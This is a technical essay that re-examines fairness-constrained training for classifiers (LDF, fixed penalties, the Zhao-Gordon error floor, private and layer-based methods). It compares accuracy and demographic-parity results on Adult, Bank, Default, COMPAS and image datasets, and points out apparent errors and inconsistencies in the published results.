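The unconstrained index does not fit this explanation. It was 0.4465 in the LDF paper and only 0.299 in the later one, a difference of more than four times the standard deviation between folds. The age groups or the features may have differed. It is also possible that Fioretto and colleagues used the large file but gave extra weight to customers who opened a deposit, which would have produced more positive predictions and lower accuracy, though they do not mention doing so.

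How impressive LDF's result is depends on which file the experiments used. With the balanced file, a mixture of the unconstrained network and the constant prediction would be about 61% accurate at LDF's index of 0.1216, so LDF's 81.35% would be impressive. With the large file and its original class balance, the constant prediction would be fairer and more accurate than every method in the comparison.

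The sizes of the other two datasets also look wrong. Fioretto and colleagues give Adult 30,000 records and 23 features, and Default 45,000 records and 13 features. Aghaei and colleagues give the reverse, which the original sources support. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016) has 30,000 records and 23 features. Its *Adult* dataset has 48,842 records and 14 features. Removing records with unknown values leaves 45,222, and removing race leaves 13 features.

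This is probably an error in the text, since the prediction tasks and protected attributes are correct, and it would not affect the published results. It does matter for reconstructing the training, because with 36,000 training records for Adult instead of 24,000, the largest earlier estimate of the final multiplier would rise from 24 to 36.

Adult also has weaknesses as a test of fairness methods. The *fairret* experiments left it out, following the advice of an earlier review that criticised its age, noisy data, coding mistakes and contrived prediction task. The records come from the 1994 census database, and the $50,000 income cutoff does not correspond to any real decision about these people.

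### Fixed weight or learned multiplier

The results on Adult provide almost no evidence that learning the multiplier helps. The fixed penalty's accuracy was within 0.02 points of LDF's, and its index was only 0.008 higher. Most of the improvement on this dataset came from simply adding the mean-score gap to the loss.

Bank is where the two differ. The fixed penalty lost 5.13 points of accuracy and left the index slightly above its starting value. This is strange, because a heavier weight should not widen the gap it penalises. Let network 0 have the lowest possible loss, and let network 1 have the lowest possible loss plus gap. Then

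loss₀ ≤ loss₁

loss₁ + gap₁ ≤ loss₀ + gap₀

Adding the two lines gives gap₁ ≤ gap₀. So if training had found the true minimum in both cases, the mean-score gap on the training data could not have grown.

The result must therefore have another cause. Training may have failed to find a good solution with the full penalty applied from the first epoch, whereas LDF's multiplier starts at zero, which gives the network time to learn the task. The mean-score gap may also have closed while the thresholded decisions stayed unequal, or it may have closed only on the training data. Fioretto and colleagues reported the DT index but not the mean-score gap, so we cannot tell from their results which of these happened.

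They tried only one fixed weight, 1.0, and used the same value in their experiments on power grids, gas pipelines and transprecision computing, so they apparently did not tune it for fairness. A weight of 0.3 or 3 might have worked on Bank. Because the fairness problem has only one multiplier, a handful of training runs could have tested a useful range.

The engineering problems have many more constraints, and LDF's advantage there was often much larger. On a power grid with 30 connection points, the average error in predicted generator output was 3.35% without constraints, 0.31% with fixed weights and 0.0055% with LDF. In the gas experiments, fixed weights increased eight of the nine reported errors compared with no constraints, while LDF matched or reduced all nine. Nobody could try every combination of weights for hundreds of constraints, so learning the weights is much more useful there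 than with a single fairness gap.

The transprecision results show how much the comparison can depend on training details. In Fioretto and colleagues' January 2020 version, fixed weights produced fewer violations of the constraint on bits than LDF, but less accurate predictions. With 1,000 training examples, the average number of violations was 233 without constraints, 66 with LDF and 31 with fixed weights. The April version used a different loss and a multiplier step size ten times as large, among other changes. In that version, fixed weights produced the most violations at every training size.

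### Allowing part of the gap

An appendix to the April version contains two further fairness experiments. One tracks accuracy and the DT index on validation data during training. LDF's index was lower than the other methods' from early in training, which is hard to reconcile with a multiplier that starts at zero and rises by at most 0.0001 per epoch.

In the other experiment, LDF penalised the gap only above a chosen limit, which was 5%, 20% or 50% of the difference between the groups' base rates in the original data. The table also includes the fully constrained and unconstrained networks for comparison. Each cell gives the accuracy and then the DT index.

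| Slack | Adult | Default | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.35%, 0.0545 | 81.66%, 0.0101 | 81.35%, 0.1216 |
| 5% | 83.36%, 0.0567 | 81.64%, 0.0073 | 81.61%, 0.1556 |
| 20% | 83.39%, 0.0586 | 81.62%, 0.0087 | 82.15%, 0.2437 |
| 50% | 83.58%, 0.0812 | 81.59%, 0.0092 | 82.51%, 0.3372 |
| No constraint | 84.23%, 0.1853 | 81.60%, 0.0162 | 82.57%, 0.4465 |

Fioretto and colleagues write that accuracy falls as the slack grows, but in their results it rises on Adult and Bank, as one would expect from a looser constraint. It falls only on Default, by 0.05 points between the smallest and largest slack. All three Default networks with slack had a lower index than the one without, which again suggests that differences of this size on Default are noise.

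Bank gives the clearest picture of what each further reduction in the index costs:

| Change in DT index | Accuracy lost | Points lost per 0.1 of index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4465 to 0.3372 | 0.06 points | 0.05 |
| 0.3372 to 0.2437 | 0.36 points | 0.39 |
| 0.2437 to 0.1556 | 0.54 points | 0.61 |
| 0.1556 to 0.1216 | 0.26 points | 0.76 |

The first third of the reduction in the index lowered accuracy very little, and each later step lowered it more. A bank that could accept an index of 0.34 would lose almost no accuracy. On Adult, the early reductions had a larger effect. Accuracy fell by 0.65 points as the index went from 0.1853 to 0.0812, or 0.62 points per 0.1 of index.

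Even without slack, the index stopped at 0.05 on Adult and 0.12 on Bank. Some of this presumably comes from the mismatch between average scores and thresholded decisions, which a larger multiplier would not remove. The rest could be a gap in mean scores that training had not finished closing, or one that reopened on the test data.

### Results from the January version

The January version reported DTDI, the index that compares similar people. It used the reoffending dataset COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute, instead of Bank, and did not include Zafar's method.

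| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | DTDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | No constraint | 84.88% | 0.3517 |
| | Fixed penalty | 84.39% | 0.3281 |
| | LDF | 83.50% | 0.2453 |
| Default | No constraint | 82.04% | 0.1216 |
| | Fixed penalty | 82.24% | 0.1168 |
| | LDF | 82.02% | 0.1066 |
| COMPAS | No constraint | 96.81% | 1.6012 |
| | Fixed penalty | 96.63% | 1.5959 |
| | LDF | 94.32% | 1.4120 |

LDF reduced DTDI by 30% on Adult, while accuracy fell by 1.38 points. On Default and COMPAS it reduced DTDI by only 12%, and accuracy fell by 0.02 points on Default and 2.49 on COMPAS. These reductions are smaller than those in the DT index on Adult and Bank, as expected if the constraint applied to group averages rather than to differences between similar people. A constant prediction would also have a DTDI of zero, since everyone would get the same outcome.

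The fixed penalty hardly changed DTDI on any dataset, but it also reduced accuracy less than LDF did on all three. On Adult, LDF lowered DTDI by 0.083 more than the fixed penalty did, and accuracy by 0.89 points more. The difference may be due only to LDF ending up with a heavier penalty, in which case a larger fixed weight might have given the same result.

The COMPAS accuracy of 97% is suspiciously high. Tran and colleagues' unconstrained network predicted reoffending within two years with 68.3% accuracy. The January version says only that the task is to predict whether someone will commit another crime, but its file has 10,500 records, as many as the one Aghaei and colleagues used to predict violent crime, so the task may have been the same. Violent reoffending is rarer, which makes always predicting "no" more accurate, but the counts Le Quy and colleagues give for their version of that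 task put the accuracy of doing so at only about 84%. One of the features may have revealed the outcome.

The unconstrained networks also differed between the two versions, with accuracy on Adult of 84.88% in January and 84.23% in April. A change of loss may explain the difference, because the January version describes the loss inconsistently, as cross-entropy in one sentence and mean squared error in another. The April LDF network lost 0.88 points on Adult relative to the April baseline, but would have lost 1.53 relative to the January one.

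## What equal positive rates cost in later theory and tests

In the original experiments, LDF lost about one point of accuracy on both Adult and Bank. Some error is unavoidable under demographic parity when base rates differ. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) derives a lower bound on this error that applies to every classifier.

### A floor on the two groups' errors

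Each mistake moves a group's count of positive predictions away from its count of true positives by at most one. A group's positive rate therefore can't differ from its base rate by more than its error rate:

| positive rate − base rate | ≤ error rate

The difference between the two base rates is at most the sum of three distances: from A's base rate to A's positive rate, from there to B's positive rate, and from there to B's base rate. The middle distance is the DT index, and the error rates limit the other two. Rearranging gives

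error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ difference in base rates − DT index

In the Adult dataset, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than $50,000, a difference of 19.7 percentage points. If a classifier has equal positive rates for men and women, its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 19.7%, so at least one group has an error rate of 9.85% or more.

Overall accuracy can suffer much less, because it weights each group by its size. Women make up 32.7% of the dataset, so a classifier that misclassified 19.7% of women and no men would have an overall error of 0.327 × 0.197, or 6.4%. If women made up only 5% of the data, the same error rate among women would give an overall error of about 1%.

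The floor is a lower bound on total error, not on the increase in error, and real networks usually make many errors already. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on Adult with an adversary trained to predict gender from the last hidden layer, and measured the DT index on thresholded predictions. The last column below applies the formula to their results.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of group error rates | DT index | Floor on the sum |
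|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Adding an adversary with a weight of 5 removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The floor rose by 0.157, but the sum of the error rates rose by only 0.020. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and barely changed the index, so that further loss came from the training method rather than from parity itself.

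A network that already makes mistakes can approach parity by changing which mistakes it makes. The lender's network refused 240 people in group B, 100 of whom repaid. Approving 80 of the 240 at random would equalise the positive rates and admit about 33 repayers and 47 defaulters. The network would then make about 13 more mistakes among 1,000 people, lowering accuracy by 1.3 points. If its scores help at all to predict which of the 240 repaid, approving the 80 highest scorers should add fewer mistakes.

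### When the labels are wrong

These calculations treat every prediction that differs from the label as a mistake. If the labels are biased, the measured loss of accuracy isn't the true loss.

Suppose 50 of a company's 100 men and 50 of its 100 women deserve promotion. Its records show promotions for all 50 of those men but only 30 of those women. Three classifiers all promote the 50 deserving men and differ only in their treatment of women:

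| Women promoted | Accuracy against the labels | Accuracy against merit |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 in the records | 100% | 90% |
| All 50 who deserve it | 90% | 100% |
| The 30 in the records and 20 who don't deserve it | 90% | 80% |

The last two classifiers both satisfy parity and both appear to lose 10 points. They score the same on the DT index and on accuracy against the labels, even though one is always right and the other does worse than copying the biased records.

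In *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that accuracy is a poor guide when the labels are biased. They also report average precision and the area under the ROC curve (a measure of how well scores rank people), hoping to reduce the problem somewhat. But both are calculated from the same labels, so I expect them to help little.

Repayment labels are less open to this objection, although a lender has them only for people it approved in the past.

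### Accuracy with and without privacy

Tran and colleagues compared PF-LD, their private version of the Lagrangian method, with three other fairness methods. Zafar's method and Agarwal and colleagues' method offer no privacy. Mozannar and colleagues' method randomly alters the recorded groups to keep them private, then applies Agarwal and colleagues' method. Each cell gives accuracy, then the parity gap, averaged over five folds. When there are more than two groups, the gap is the largest difference between any two.

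| Dataset | No constraint | Zafar | Agarwal | Mozannar (private) | PF-LD (private) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, 2 age groups | 80.0%, 0.299 | 78.0%, 0.030 | 77.2%, 0.030 | 78.4%, 0.131 | 79.3%, 0.126 |
| Adult, gender | 84.8%, 0.181 | 82.7%, 0.039 | 78.9%, 0.044 | 79.2%, 0.063 | 79.9%, 0.019 |
| COMPAS, gender | 68.3%, 0.121 | 63.4%, 0.023 | 64.3%, 0.048 | 66.4%, 0.092 | 66.7%, 0.098 |
| Bank, 3 age groups | 80.7%, 0.317 | – | 77.1%, 0.067 | 79.7%, 0.261 | 81.1%, 0.218 |
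| Bank, 5 age groups | 80.7%, 0.341 | – | 75.7%, 0.091 | 77.4%, 0.336 | 80.5%, 0.193 |

PF-LD mostly lost less accuracy than the non-private methods but left a larger gap. The exception was the Adult dataset, where it had the smallest gap of any method but lost 4.9 points of accuracy. On COMPAS, PF-LD reduced the gap by 0.023, less than its standard deviation of 0.037 between folds.

PF-LD's advantage over Mozannar and colleagues' method was largest with five groups. Their method hardly reduced the gap, since the noise it needs grows with the number of groups. PF-LD reduced it by 43% and lost only 0.2 points of accuracy.

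The comparison leaves out the Lagrangian method without privacy, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. The results give some indirect evidence, because violations were smaller and accuracy was slightly lower under weaker privacy guarantees. Tran and colleagues don't specify whether they measured violations on decisions or scores.

### Equal losses, unequal decisions

The 2026 benchmark by Kliachkin and colleagues included a test on US census survey data from 17,917 people in Oklahoma. The networks predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the two groups were white and non-white people. The networks did not receive race as an input.

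The constraint allowed the groups' average cross-entropy to differ by at most 0.005. Four algorithms tried to enforce it:

- **Augmented Lagrangian** combines a multiplier with a squared penalty.
- **Smoothed augmented Lagrangian** also keeps the weights close to a running average of their past values.
- **Switching subgradient** takes a step to lower the loss when the estimated violation is within a tolerance, and otherwise takes a step to lower the violation.
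- **Stochastic Ghost** solves a small approximate problem at each step, and combines the answers from several batches to correct for sampling bias.

The baselines were an unconstrained network and one with a fixed penalty on differences in accuracy. The benchmark's parity measure uses thresholded decisions and, for two groups, equals half the DT index, so the table shows twice its value. The last column gives the Wasserstein distance between the groups' predictions. All figures are means on test data over ten runs, with standard deviations for the first two columns.

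| Method | Accuracy | DT index | Distance between predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 79.1% ± 1.9 | 0.196 ± 0.010 | 0.183 |
| Fixed penalty | 78.9% ± 1.9 | 0.182 ± 0.032 | 0.059 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 75.6% ± 0.7 | 0.116 ± 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 77.7% ± 1.3 | 0.166 ± 0.012 | 0.170 |
| Switching subgradient | 78.8% ± 2.0 | 0.206 ± 0.036 | 0.018 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 76.1% ± 2.0 | 0.172 ± 0.048 | 0.161 |

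The switching subgradient method satisfied the loss constraint best on the training data, yet its DT index was slightly higher than that of the unconstrained network. Its predictions also had almost the same distribution in both groups. Most of them were near the middle of the range, so small differences between groups could still put many people on opposite sides of the threshold. This result on real data is strong evidence that nearly equal scores don't guarantee nearly equal positive rates.

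The plain augmented Lagrangian had the lowest index on test data, but the smoothed version had the lower index of the two on training data (0.148 against 0.166). I put little weight on their ranking because the test set had only 1,792 people.

None of the constrained algorithms met the loss limit reliably. On validation data, the unconstrained network exceeded it by 0.020 on average, both augmented Lagrangian methods by about 0.007 and switching subgradient by 0.003. For Stochastic Ghost, the paper gives two different sets of final settings, with average violations of 0.015 and 0.085.

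The base rates were 30.8% and 20.7%, so a perfect classifier would have had an index of 0.101. Every network in the table had a larger index. The error floor therefore required no loss of accuracy, and the losses came from the particular constraint and the difficulty of training with it.

### Mean-score penalties on standard datasets

Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets. One of their methods, DiffDP, adds a fixed-weight penalty on the gap between the groups' mean scores, so it is close to LDF without the changing multiplier. They measured parity on thresholded decisions and on scores. For scores, they used the area between the groups' cumulative distributions, which is never smaller than the gap in mean scores.

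Their unconstrained networks show how different the two measurements can be:

| Dataset | Accuracy | DT index | Area between score distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 85.4% | 0.167 | 0.184 |
| Adult, race | 85.2% | 0.122 | 0.126 |
| Bank, age | 91.2% | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| COMPAS, gender | 67.1% | 0.134 | 0.058 |
| CelebA (attractiveness), gender | 78.2% | 0.524 | 0.377 |

On COMPAS, the mean-score gap was at most 0.058, less than half the DT index. A method that penalises average scores would start with a much weaker signal there than on Adult.

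Two rows also raise questions about the original LDF results. The Bank network's 91.2% accuracy on the file with 41,188 records supports the suspicion that Fioretto and colleagues used different data. Their unconstrained index for race on Adult, 0.1853, is well above the 0.122 here and within this section's range for gender, 0.167 to 0.189. They may have grouped the races differently, or the published results may be for gender.

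Raising DiffDP's penalty weight generally lowered both measures of disparity and reduced accuracy, so a user could choose how much accuracy to give up for lower disparity. Adversarial training was much harder to control. Fairness varied more than accuracy during training on the tabular and image data. Stopping only once the learning rate was very small gave steadier results.

A penalty called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) had the best overall trade-off, ahead of DiffDP, although it did less well on images. HSIC measures whether people with similar predictions tend to belong to the same group, so it can detect differences in the spread or shape of the scores that a comparison of averages misses.

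Han and colleagues also warn that some popular datasets are poor tests because their disparities are small or unstable. The index for Bank, for instance, had a standard deviation of 0.043 across ten runs, about 40% of its mean.

### A layer that enforces equal averages

A penalty encourages parity but does not guarantee it. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, by Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, instead adds a final "fairness layer" to the network. The layer replaces each batch of outputs z with the closest values, by total squared distance, whose group averages differ by no more than a chosen limit.

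With two groups and no other constraints, this amounts to shifting every output within a group by the same amount. Suppose the average z of the lender's 600 people in group A is 0.5 higher than that of the 400 in group B. The layer closes the gap by lowering every z in A by 0.2 and raising every z in B by 0.3. The smaller group moves further because shifting its average changes fewer people's outputs.

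The layer is part of the network during training, so the cross-entropy uses the adjusted outputs. When the constraint is active, the layer also removes the part of the gradient that would change the gap between the averages. The weights then adapt to the other differences between people.

The guarantee covers the groups' average outputs, not the decisions. The layer works well for the ten applicants from earlier sections, where the average z is 0.74 in group A and −0.16 in group B. It lowers A's outputs by 0.45 and raises B's by 0.45, so the network approves three of five applicants in each group and the DT index falls from 0.4 to 0. But it has the same weakness as the covariance constraint. If one very high z in group B already made the averages equal, the layer would change nothing, even if approval rates differed. Troxell and colleagues don't constrain decisions directly, partly because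 doing so would make the layer's optimization problem non-convex.

Predictions often arrive a few at a time, and forcing equal averages in every small batch can distort them badly. For such streams, the paper uses a multiplier that keeps changing after training:

1. Start with a multiplier of zero.
2. For each batch, choose outputs that minimise the squared change plus multiplier × batch size × gap.
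3. Add to the multiplier a step size times batch size × (gap − limit), but never let it fall below zero.
4. Shrink the step size as more batches arrive.

Individual batches can exceed the limit, but Troxell and colleagues prove that the average gap, weighted by batch size, eventually falls to the limit or below. Their bound on the excess shrinks with the fourth root of the number of batches, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many batches. A batch has a gap only if it includes members of both groups, so the method can't be used to decide on one applicant at a time. An applicant's result can also depend on who else is in the batch.

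In the tests, a standard image network (ResNet-18) predicted whether people were over 30 with about 77% accuracy in batches of 256, but with less than 60% in batches of 14 (the number of protected groups). The paper claims a modest advantage for the streaming method at the smallest batch sizes, but according to its own algorithm and results, enforcing the limit in every batch was slightly more accurate there (59.4% against 57.6%).

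### The layer against penalties and later correction

Troxell and colleagues compared the layer with fixed penalties and with projection, which trains an ordinary network and applies the same adjustment afterwards. In the image tests, the models predicted smiling on CelebA and age on FairFace, another set of face images. All the methods met the limits on average outputs.

| Network | CelebA: layer | CelebA: projection | FairFace: layer | FairFace: projection |
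|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 91.8% | 88.8% | 80.8% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.4% | 88.5% | 76.2% | 74.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 77.5% | 75.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 91.5% | 89.3% | 76.2% | 73.9% |
| Small network trained from scratch | 81.4% | 80.9% | 67.3% | 67.0% |

Training with the layer gained between 0.3 and 4.3 points over projection. The paper's table doesn't include an unconstrained network, so it doesn't show how much the constraint itself reduced accuracy.

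The penalties did terribly, with accuracies of about 50% on CelebA and 55% on FairFace. But the test was a hard one for them. The average outputs could differ by only 0.001 on CelebA and 0.0001 on FairFace, and the penalty used the squared gap, whose slope almost vanishes that close to zero. In the lender's earlier example, the loss rose by 0.8 per unit of gap near parity. Holding a squared gap at 0.0001 would take a weight of about

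0.8 ÷ (2 × 0.0001) = 4,000

whereas a weight of 0.8 on the absolute gap was enough. When the paper made the limits ten times looser, the penalised ResNet-18 rose to 70.5% on CelebA, though every penalised network stayed at about 55% on FairFace.

A smaller test used 2,102 loan applications to the US Small Business Administration, split at random 25 times. The protected attributes were whether a business was rural and whether it was new. The layer improved the area under the ROC curve by an average of 1.5% over projection. A penalty with a weight of 1,000 made the network give every applicant the same prediction, and smaller weights were hard to tune. Troxell and colleagues report the same trouble with absolute penalties. This is some evidence against such penalties, but Troxell and colleagues did not test a multiplier that starts at zero and rises during training, as LDF's does.

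The layer ranked first on 22 to 27 of 32 synthetic datasets, depending on the batch sizes. These datasets had continuous outcomes, so no threshold was involved. The layer did worse on six to eight datasets that also confined predictions to a narrow range.

### Group thresholds after training

Projection shifts each group's outputs by a constant, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. Those thresholds equalise average outputs, but a lender would normally choose thresholds that equalise positive rates. The tests therefore don't show how the layer, or LDF, would compare with that simpler correction.

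In theory, group thresholds should do well on accuracy. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities that use all the available information, including group. Approving someone with score s, instead of refusing them, changes the expected number of mistakes from s to 1 − s, an increase of 1 − 2s. That increase is 0.02 for a score of 0.49 and 0.40 for a score of 0.30. Changing a group's positive rate therefore adds the fewest expected mistakes when the decisions changed are those with scores closest to 0.5, and moving the group's threshold changes exactly those decisions.

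The pair of thresholds that closes the gap in approval rates with the fewest expected mistakes also depends on group size. One extra approval in group B narrows the lender's gap by 1/400, while one extra refusal in group A narrows it by 1/600. The lender should therefore accept 1.5 times as many expected mistakes per changed decision in B. Thresholds of 0.54 in A and 0.44 in B achieve this ratio, with 0.08 and 0.12 expected mistakes per changed decision. If a gap remained, the lender would move both thresholds further from 0.5 in the same proportion.

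This also helps explain why the first reductions in the DT index reduced accuracy so little on Bank in the original experiments. The first decisions to change involve people for whom either outcome is about equally likely, and later ones involve people whose outcomes are easier to predict.

Group thresholds and the fairness layer both require each applicant's group at the time of the decision, as Zhao and Gordon point out for corrections like group thresholds. Both therefore raise the problem of disparate treatment. A single network with no group input avoids this problem but may lose more accuracy.
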